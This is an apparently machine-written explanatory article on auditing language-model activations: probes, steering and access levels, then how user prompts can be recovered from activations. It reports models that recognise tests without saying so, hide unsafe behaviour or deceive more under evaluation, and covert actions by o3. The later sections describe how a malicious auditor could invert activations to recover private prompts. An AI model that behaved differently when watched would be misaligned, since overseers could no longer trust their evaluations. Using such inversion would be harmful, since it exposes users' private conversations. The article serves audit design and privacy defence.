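# Giving External Auditors Access to Model Activations Without Leaking User Data or Model Secrets

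## What activations are and why outside auditors ask for them

Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers have learned to read things from them that the model's answers may not show, such as signs of deception. Outside auditors, the people or organisations who independently examine a developer's model and report on its safety, want access to activations for this reason. Developers have grounds to be careful about granting it, because activations carry traces of the text that produced them, which may be a user's private conversation, and expose details of the model that the developer keeps secret.

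### One prompt, from text to probabilities

Suppose a user types "My doctor thinks I have cancer" into a chat service. Leading commercial developers rarely publish the inner dimensions of their models, so this example uses Olmo 3 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI has released in full, including its training data. The model has about seven billion weights (the fixed numbers, learned in training, that define a model). It has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

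A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common short words usually get one token each, so this prompt has about six, not counting the markers a chat service adds. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens for the model's reasoning version. The model stores a row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, in a table called the embedding matrix. It looks up the rows for the prompt's six tokens, which gives six vectors. At this stage the vector for "doctor" is the same as in any other prompt that contains the word.

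Then come the layers. In each one, an attention step lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a small network then works on each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vector that came in, so the vector keeps its width of 4,096 all the way up. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, write $a_\ell^i$ for the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for the embedding. In that notation, and with $F_\ell$ for everything layer $\ell$ computes, one step is

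$$a_\ell^i = a_{\ell-1}^i + F_\ell\left(a_{\ell-1}^1, \dots, a_{\ell-1}^i\right).$$

Each of these vectors is an activation, which researchers also call a "hidden state" or "internal state". The formula matters for privacy because the layer's input at position $i$ includes every token from the first through $i$. The activation at "doctor" depends only on "My doctor", while the activation at "cancer" can contain information about all six words.

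After layer 32 a second matrix, the unembedding matrix, turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Its shape is width by vocabulary, the embedding matrix turned on its side, as the list of model parts in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. A function called softmax converts the scores $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

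$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The service picks the next token according to these 100,278 probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The reply's tokens have activations too.

A 30-character sentence of six tokens produces 786,432 numbers, because each of the model's 32 layers produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the precision at which Ettinger and colleagues trained the model, a single activation vector takes 8 kilobytes and the sentence takes about 1.6 megabytes. A conversation that fills the model's window of some 65,000 tokens would produce about 17 gigabytes. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 64 layers of width 5,120, would produce two and a half times as much per token.

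### What an auditor does with activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one thing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind builds them to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers collect texts, label each one as an attack or not, run them all through the model and save the activations $x_j$ from one layer near the middle. In its most basic form the probe is a vector $w$ of the same width as an activation, plus an offset $b$. Its score for a text of $n$ tokens is

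$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b,$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until attacks score high and harmless texts score low. On Olmo 3 7B such a probe would consist of 4,097 numbers. Running it costs almost nothing, because the model has computed the activations anyway: the best probes of Kramár and colleagues roughly matched a second language model reading the same text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now uses probes in the live Gemini service. Their weakness is new kinds of input. Probes that had learned from short prompts did badly on long ones, so an auditor has to check a probe on text that resembles real use, and the best source of such text is real users. For lies, the evidence is promising but narrower. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. On models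 of 1.5 billion weights the probes did no better than chance; above 7 billion they reached 70–80% accuracy, and over 90% on versions trained to reason at length. An argument for a wrong quiz answer is still some distance from a lie that a model tells in pursuit of a goal.

An auditor can use a probe only to test for something they already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders can help them find other things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. The list is much longer than the activation is wide. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* uses 32 features per unit of width, which would come to 131,072 on Olmo 3 7B. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest and judging what they have in common. In 2026, Anthropic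 applied the method to training transcripts of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, an automated system flagged transcripts in which certain features were unusually strong. In one of them, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words like "dishonest". The label is an interpretation and doesn't establish that the model felt guilt, but the feature helped a human reader find a workaround worth examining among far more transcripts than anyone could read.

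Steering goes one step further and changes the activations while the model runs. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues subtracted the activations of the second from those of the first, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction $\hat{v}_\ell$ at each layer. Steering then means replacing an activation $a_\ell^i$ with

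$$a_\ell^i + \alpha\, m_\ell\, \hat{v}_\ell,$$

where $m_\ell$ is the typical size of an activation at that layer and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. A push towards the evaluator side made Olmo 3 7B's reasoning version talk more about being in a test, by up to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The effect on the larger Olmo model was only about 0.2, and hard pushes made one other model return empty answers. What steering adds is evidence of cause. A probe can show that some piece of information is present in the activations, but the model may make no use of it; if adding the direction changes the behaviour, that direction can at least influence what the model does. Steering also asks more of the developer than a probe does, because the auditor has to intervene in a running model and a file of saved activations won't do.

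### Why the answers alone can mislead

Giving auditors access to activations is worth the trouble only if they can't learn the same things by questioning the model and reading its replies. Questioning may not be enough, most obviously because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings of this kind. In some, models concealed unsafe behaviour under test conditions, and in others they deceived more on benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversation. In both cases, the test is a poor guide to how the model will behave with users.

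Recent models often detect that they are being tested. Forkast, a trade news outlet, reported that the evaluation firm Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on the model that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

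That evaluator could at least read the remarks. In each of the six open models that Heidari and colleagues studied, a probe at the best layer could tell test prompts from real conversations, scoring above 0.7 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness of being tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had already found that probes could make the same distinction in Llama 3.3 70B, and their probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. Heidari and colleagues compared chat messages with benchmark questions, which differ in style as well as purpose, so a probe might partly be detecting style. Still, an auditor with only the outputs could not begin to investigate the matter. Anthropic seems to take a similar view, since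 its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places its analysis of the model's internals under the question of how reliable the rest of its alignment assessment is.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines levels of auditor access to a model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means full access to the model, including its weights. Grey-box access covers the wide range in between, where the auditor can see some of the internals. The paper places "de facto" white-box access at the end of that range closest to white-box access. It lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. A common way to provide it is structured access, in which the auditor works through a controlled interface while the model stays on the developer's machines.

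| Access | What the auditor can use | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Attacks guided by probabilities; probes, if activations are included |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis, run indirectly | Sparse autoencoders, steering, further training of the model |
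| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, and copying the model |

"Grey-box" access can therefore range from the probabilities of the next token to every activation at all 32 layers, so anyone judging an audit needs to know which numbers the auditor received, from which layers, and whose text produced them.

### Who wants what protected

The user wants the text of the conversation to stay private. Someone who told a chat service about a cancer diagnosis did not expect a stranger at an auditing firm to read the conversation, and privacy law in many places limits who may see it.

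The developer wants to protect the model's weights and design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for deep access but accepts that it could expose valuable property to leaks and theft. It also notes that several developers may share one auditor, so what the auditor learns at one company could reach a competitor.

The auditor has secrets too, chiefly the test questions. A developer who knows them can train the model to pass, which makes the test worthless for that model and perhaps for the next company's. Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. But a developer who can't see what the auditor is running has a hard time checking that the auditor isn't copying the model.

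Often a fourth party owns the computers, such as a cloud company renting them to the developer. It has its own customers and reputation to protect. The other three parties have to trust it with everything they put on those computers, unless the work runs in a secure enclave (hardware that keeps its memory unreadable even to the machine's operator).

The people who will rely on the audit need its findings to be true. The auditor therefore has to know that the activations came from the model that users get, and that the developer did not withhold unfavorable ones. Keeping user data and model secrets safe does not guarantee either. For the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues ask for ways to detect such withholding or tampering.

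Casper and colleagues give an example of how these interests conflict. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is good evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to users' politics. If a classifier can, the auditor has found something important about the model, but has also built a tool that reads the political leanings of anyone whose activations it receives. Inversion, which recovers the input text from activations, exposes the whole prompt rather than one trait. An auditor could accept only a probe's score, one number instead of 786,432, but then could not train a new probe to follow up on the first one's result. The detail that makes activations useful to an auditor is also what leaks, so a workable arrangement has to let the auditor use that detail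 without being able to take a copy of it.

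## Deciding which activations an audit needs

An auditor can't leak activations that the developer never handed over, so the easiest protection is to request less. The auditor starts from the question the audit has to answer and requests the least data that could answer it. For the six-token prompt about a cancer diagnosis, taking one layer of Olmo 3 7B instead of all 32 reduces the data from 786,432 numbers to 24,576, and averaging over the tokens leaves a single vector of 4,096.

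The request has to specify tokens as well as layers, and the choice of tokens depends on whose conduct the audit covers. An auditor who wants to know what people ask a model to do needs activations from the user's message. For an audit of the model's honesty, activations from the reply are usually enough, although they also contain some information about the user's message.

The request should also say whose prompts the developer will run. If the auditor writes them, only the developer's secrets need protecting. The same goes for synthetic prompts, which another model writes to resemble real traffic, as long as that model doesn't copy details from real conversations. Users' own conversations are worth the risk mainly when the question is about real use, such as how often a model misleads its users. Sometimes the law determines which data an audit must use. New York City's Local Law 144 requires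 yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its rules require historical data and allow test data only where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, as Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Read-only access is enough for a probe. An auditor should ask for steering only to establish that an activation pattern causes a behavior, or to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. Evaluators with three weeks or less of access usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in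 2025.

### The case for deep access

As of January 2024, the known outside audits of leading private models had relied on inputs and outputs, with limited documentation at most. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues disagreed, arguing that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can try just a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thought to ask. With access to the model's internals, they argued, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently and trace them to a cause. They based this on existing research and did not measure how much each kind of access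 adds to a particular audit.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a test. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and had teams with different access look for it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This is evidence for deep access, but not specifically for access to activations, because the successful team could have found its decisive clue in the training data. The experiment also involved only one planted objective.

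Later work on a larger scale is less favourable. *AuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents as auditors on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The best tools overall were black-box ones that organised the questioning for the agent. White-box tools helped on some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use, and the researchers had to filter it in several stages before a sparse autoencoder became practical. Even then, agents sometimes failed to use relevant evidence a tool had found. Human auditors might do better, but raw activations still need much more analysis before they yield a finding.

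Activations may matter most for auditing models that rarely state their biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an auditing agent with black-box tools did better on models that stated their planted biases more often (correlation 0.79). This doesn't show that an audit using activations would succeed on the models that rarely state them.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the case for one such group, models that recognise a test without mentioning it. It cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which used probes and a tool that translates activations into words. The study found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed. Apollo wants developers to grant access to activations by default wherever an evaluator can reasonably suspect test awareness or deliberate underperformance.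 It also wants outside evaluators to be able to steer the model to suppress test awareness if the developer's own staff do so. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from this access, but parity with the developer's staff is still a sensible rule for an auditor who is trying to ask for little. If the developer needed steering to trust its own results, an outsider probably needs it too.

Auditors may not need activations even to study how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI removed the test-aware passages from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. To repeat this, an auditor doesn't need activations but does need permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't include.

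### Measuring what access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tried to measure how much access a given question needs. They varied three resources: access $\ell$, data $n$ (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute $p$ (the number of parameters in the auditor's probe). For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times with different random choices and recorded how well it performed. Where two combinations perform equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another, for example by using more queries to make up for less access.

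| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Data | 4–100 queries per estimate | 1–1,400 queries per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | 1,186–30,000 |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

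AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Goyal and colleagues number their access levels from the output inward. Level 0 is the model's answer, level 1 is the raw score or probabilities behind it, and level 2 is the hidden layer nearest the output. The "first hidden layer" in their lie-detection results is therefore almost the model's last layer (layer 78 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). An auditor who took the phrase to mean the layer nearest the input would request the wrong activations. In the two classifier tasks, however, the label $H_1$ does mean the layer nearest the input.

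### Fairness, where the outputs are enough

The fairness task asks how differently a classifier treats two groups. The gap is

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction and $A$ marks the group. A larger probe reduced the error in estimating $\Delta$ by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Opening up the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The formula suggests why: the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer and the auditor mostly needs enough of them.

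This fits the position Cen, who co-wrote the paper, took with Alur two years earlier. Cen and Alur hold that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which may be enough for many audits but not all. They see no clear need for more in a bias audit under Local Law 144 if the auditor has the right test data, because the law concerns outcomes and an auditor can estimate selection rates by sampling. Black-box tests also reveal little about the developer's technology, and the same test works on different models.

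They also offer a way to decide when an auditor needs more, which is to write the audit as a hypothesis test. The requirement becomes a function $g$ that is zero or less if the model complies. For the fairness gap, with $\eta$ as the largest gap allowed, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: \Delta - \eta \le 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: \Delta - \eta > 0.$$

The auditor sets the acceptable rate of false alarms, states their assumptions about the model and the data, and works out what evidence could lead them to reject the null hypothesis $H_0$. They don't need to request anything that couldn't affect the verdict. The choice of $H_0$ also affects the negotiation, because a developer whose model is presumed compliant has a reason to disclose as little as possible, while one whose model is presumed non-compliant has to provide the evidence that it complies.

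Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are sure to reflect how a system would behave in practice is reasonable for a hiring classifier, but much less so for a language model that can recognise a test. The claim also depends on the developer passing on the model's real answers.

### Detecting a swapped answer

Goyal and colleagues drop that last assumption in their manipulation task. The auditor sends a query $x$, and the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input $\tilde{x}$. The researchers picked $\tilde{x}$ to reverse the prediction while keeping the model about equally confident, so the swap would be hard to notice.

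Probes that saw only the prediction scored about 0.50, however much data or compute they had. Averaged over the other resources, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still holds details that later layers have discarded. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

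Those gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is a weak basis for accusing a developer of cheating on any single query, though the average includes probes that learned from one query per model and barely beat chance. The result also depends on how sophisticated the cheating is. When the researchers substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the raw score revealed the swap almost every time, because the model was close to undecided on such inputs. The experiment tested only genuine activations computed on the wrong input, not fabricated activations, which would pose a different problem.

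### Lie detection and the value of one late layer

For the lie-detection task, the researchers used Liars' Bench, a public set of honest and dishonest replies from open models. The user asks whether a statement is true, such as the claim that Bishkek is a city, and a system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the user doesn't see) tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt. At the deeper levels it also receives activations, which the researchers averaged over the reply's tokens, then compressed to 256 numbers per layer by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix.

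These are the average scores across the four models, with the largest probe:

| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the reply's token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one layer, at 97% of the model's depth | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five more layers, back to 20% of the depth | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One late layer accounts for most of the gain from access. On average, probes scored higher with that layer and 100 transcripts than without it and 3,000 transcripts, so more data could not fully replace access. Compute mattered little. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, one of the simplest probes, did as well as the larger networks in almost every case. Compressing the activations also had little effect. Giving logistic regression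 the whole activation instead of 256 numbers raised its score at the late layer by 0.003 to 0.023, depending on the model.

Mistral was an exception to the averages. There, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer (0.88) beat 100 transcripts with one (0.85), and adding a layer at 60% of the depth to the later ones still raised the score by 0.01 to 0.02. Scores from the reply text alone also differed between models. With a small probe and 3,000 transcripts, they were 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. An auditor who has worked out what to request for one model should therefore check that it also suits the next.

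A bigger problem was that the finished probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. In two of these, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model either claims not to know the answer to their question or picks a different answer from its usual one. In a third, the model misdescribes its own character. With all the layers and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Llama's probe scored 0.81 on false self-descriptions but 0.49 on false choices, which is no better than chance.

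More access did not reliably fix this. On Qwen, going from reply text to full access raised the score for false denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87, but on Llama's false choices, the probe scored highest with token probabilities (0.57) and did worse once it had the hidden layers. Adding transcripts of the original kind of lie also tended to lower scores slightly after about 560 transcripts.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes overfitted to the lies in their training data, and the system prompt may be part of the reason. The probe is never given the prompt, but the reply's activations depend on every earlier token, including the instruction to deceive. A probe could therefore score very well by detecting the instruction rather than the lie. In an audit of a model that lies without being told to, there would be no such instruction to detect.

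The study has other limits. Two of its three tasks use tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, trained on artificial data. All the auditors are simulated and learn from examples with known answers. A real auditor would have to establish those answers first. A human with the same resources might find a better method than any of these probes, so the scores are a lower bound on what each level of access allows. They are most useful for deciding what to ask for first.

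### Standard access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, which would be faster than negotiating every request from scratch. At Level 1, which is black-box, the auditor can query the model, read its raw reasoning, switch safety filters on and off, and try versions without safety training. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how the model picks its tokens. Only Level 3 includes activations, along with gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output) and training with the auditor's own objective. Auditors get at least 20 business days at Levels 1 and 2, and more at Level 3. Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and Level 3 for step changes or for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the audit's result.

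In January 2026 they called Level 3 experimental and wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Developers have since begun hosting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with much wider access.

The levels are useful for describing what an auditor received, but less useful for keeping a request small. An auditor who needs one late layer to detect lies would have to request Level 3, which also includes gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full internal evaluation reports. At Level 2, the same auditor would have token probabilities, which scored 0.90 instead of 0.98 in Goyal and colleagues' test. Charnock and colleagues say a company need not offer the same level on every dimension, and they recommend limiting evaluators to the information their role requires. It makes sense for a request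 to name the level for orientation and then list the exact items.

### A request for a lie-detection audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a customer-service model lies to users when its instructions give it a reason to. The model has 80 layers of width 8,192, like Llama 3.3 70B. The auditor first asks it each factual question several times in neutral terms, to find out what it takes to be true. Black-box access is enough for that. Then comes the request for activations:

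| Item | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Layer 78 only, with layer 48 in reserve | Most of the gain came from this depth; Mistral also gained at 60% |
| Tokens | The reply, averaged into one vector per transcript | The audit concerns the model's own statements |
| Form | 256 numbers per transcript, which the developer computes with an agreed random matrix | Compression cost little accuracy |
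| Other data | Reply text and a summary of its token probabilities | The probes in the experiment had these too |
| Prompts | 2,000 by the auditor: 500 for each of four kinds of lie, about half of them leading to honest replies | No user data, and more variety than one kind of lie |
| Steering | None | A probe only needs saved activations |
| Time | 20 business days with one fixed version of the model | Room to repeat failed tests |

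The activations in this request come to 512,000 numbers, or about one megabyte at two bytes each. If the conversations averaged 150 tokens, every activation from every layer would take up about 390 gigabytes. The smaller file leaves far less to protect, but it isn't automatically safe, since even a short vector can reveal something about the text behind it. Goyal and colleagues needed only 1.2 GPU-hours to run about 5,400 transcripts through Llama, so most of the 20 days would go to writing prompts and checking which replies are really lies.

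The auditor trains the probe on three kinds of lie and tests it on the fourth, repeating this until each kind has been held out once. Goyal and colleagues did not try training on a mixture, so this approach is reasonable but may not work. If the probe fails on the held-out kind, the auditor should ask for new kinds of lie before asking for more layers, because adding layers helped unevenly when probes faced unfamiliar kinds of lie. Signs that the model recognises the test would justify requesting steering.

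The audit needs real conversations only if the probe proves reliable, and even then the auditor doesn't have to receive them. A linear probe on the 256 compressed numbers is only 257 numbers long, so the auditor can give it to the developer, who runs it on live traffic and reports how many replies scored above a threshold both sides fixed in advance.

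## How much of a user's prompt can be recovered from activations

When an audit needs activations from real conversations, the developer has to assume that the recipient can turn many of them back into text. Researchers have recovered short prompts word for word from the activations at every position of one layer. They have usually recovered the topic and some of the words from a single activation. How much text a recipient can recover from a file depends on what the file contains and what the recipient can do with it, above all whether they can compute activations for texts they choose.

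### Why different prompts give different activations

Many of the individual steps inside a language model discard information. Attention blends several vectors into one, for instance, and another step rescales vectors so that differences in their size disappear. It would be reasonable to expect that two different prompts sometimes end in the same activation, which would make exact recovery impossible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Write $a(s;\theta)$ for the activation at the last token of prompt $s$, after the last layer of a model with weights $\theta$. Their theorem is that, with probability one,

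$$s \neq s' \implies a(s;\theta) \neq a(s';\theta)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The theorem assumes a model that processes text from left to right, as chat models do, with a finite vocabulary and at least one attention head (a unit that draws information from earlier positions) in every layer. The model's components must be real-analytic, which means they are so smooth that a convergent power series describes them exactly near any point. The weights start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

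The proof takes two prompts and asks which weights would make them collide. Let

$$h(\theta) = \left\| a(s;\theta) - a(s';\theta) \right\|^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the two activations are equal. Since the model is real-analytic, so is $h$. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in their last token, one can switch off the layers, so that the activation is just that token's embedding plus a marker of its position. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position copies from the place where they first differ. Such weights exist for every pair of prompts, so random starting weights avoid a collision with probability one. There are only finitely many prompts of limited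 length, so this holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. A gradient step replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. Such a step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot collapse a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

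This is a strong result, but measurements are more informative for a real model. The theorem rules out only identical activations, not nearly identical ones, which a computer's limited precision can round to the same values. It also doesn't strictly cover every model in use. Developers usually train with variants of gradient descent such as Adam, and many large models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, a switch that isn't smooth. Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, also breaks the theorem's assumptions.

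Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions, which they defined as two last-token activations less than $10^{-6}$ apart. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code through several models, compared every pair of prompts (about five billion), and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the model and 0.620 after the last layer, so the prompts became easier to tell apart with depth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave some 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B. They found no collisions in this test, or in quantized models with up to 70 billion weights.

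### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so someone who knows the beginning of a prompt has only one unknown token to find at the next position. SipIt, the algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, works through a prompt this way from left to right.

If the vocabulary has three words, "I", "am" and "ill", an attacker who holds the activations of a two-word prompt at one layer can recover the prompt one word at a time. They run the model on each of the three words and compare the results with the activation at the first position. Only "I" matches. Next they run "I I", "I am" and "I ill" and compare the activations at the second position, where only "I am" matches. This takes at most six runs, while trying every two-word prompt would take up to nine. For a twenty-word prompt, recovering one word at a time takes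 at most 60 runs, while trying every prompt would take up to about 3.5 billion.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, SipIt needs at most $T|V|$ checks, although there are $|V|^T$ possible prompts. On Olmo 3 7B, the six tokens of "My doctor thinks I have cancer" would take at most 601,668 checks, although there are about $10^{30}$ possible prompts of that length. SipIt usually needs far fewer checks because it uses gradients to try the most promising tokens first.

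SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly on GPT-2 Small, an early open model, in 28 seconds on average. A tenth of those prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on predictable text. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 65 minutes per prompt. SipIt also made no errors on ten-token prompts with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to four bits. It took 112 seconds on Mistral and 549 on Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large, and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

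Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reran the published SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts, and it recovered all of them from GPT-2's last layer. They used their own slower, less accurate variant to study which tokens are recovered incorrectly. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly in its standard setting and 97.5% with a longer search and 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. Most of the failures were on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. It recovered names, technical terms and numbers almost perfectly. In the prompt about cancer, such an attack would be more likely to miss "my" or "have" than "doctor" or "cancer".

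They also found that an attacker can tell whether the recovery worked without seeing the original prompt. Running the recovered text through the model reproduces the leaked activations almost exactly if every token is right. A wrong token causes a jump in the error that spreads to every later position. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones.

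### An auditor who can query the model but has no weights

SipIt requires the activation at every position of one layer and a way to compute activations for candidate texts. Gradients speed up the search but aren't strictly necessary. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the last activation alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

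Under structured access, the weights stay with the developer, but an auditor who can submit prompts and read the resulting activations can still run the attack on the developer's servers. Trying tokens in random order, the auditor would need about 300,000 queries on average to recover the six-token prompt from Olmo 3 7B, which would take about 50 minutes at 100 queries a second. A lie-detection audit with 2,000 prompts needs far fewer queries, so a developer who counts them would notice the excess.

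But the auditor can have any public language model rank the likely next tokens, which works much better than trying tokens in random order. If the right token were the fiftieth guess on average, 300 queries would be enough. A simple limit on the number of queries won't stop that, but the developer could look for long runs of prompts that differ only in their last token. These figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment. The gradient-free version of SipIt ran on GPT-2 with direct access to the weights, whereas a remote interface would add delays and small numerical differences between runs.

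The auditor's queries would also have to match the original conversation closely, with activations from the same layer of the same model version and the same hidden instructions before the user's message. Most importantly, the auditor would need the user's activations from the first unknown token onwards. If the developer shares activations from the reply only, the auditor cannot search one token at a time and has to guess the whole prompt before comparing activations. An auditor checking the model's honesty would lose little under this restriction, because they usually need only the reply.

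A developer can also avoid the problem by never giving the same auditor both users' activations and query access to the layer they came from. The lie-detection audit with 2,000 prompts, for instance, does not need users' activations.

### Attacks on the whole prompt at once

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) include "a malicious third-party auditor" in the threat model of *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. This auditor has permission to read activations for safety work but secretly keeps them to invert later. They consider an auditor with the model's weights and one without.

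With the weights, the attack begins with made-up input vectors, one for each position, and adjusts them until they produce the leaked activations. If $\psi_\ell$ stands for the first $\ell$ layers and $a_\ell$ for the leaked activations, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; d\left(\psi_\ell(w),\, a_\ell\right),$$

where $d$ measures distance, and then replaces each vector in $\hat{w}$ with the token whose embedding is most similar. Dong and colleagues call this Embedding Recovery. It works well on shallow layers. On deeper ones the gradients that guide the search explode, reaching a size of around $10^{12}$ by layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, and the search gets stuck.

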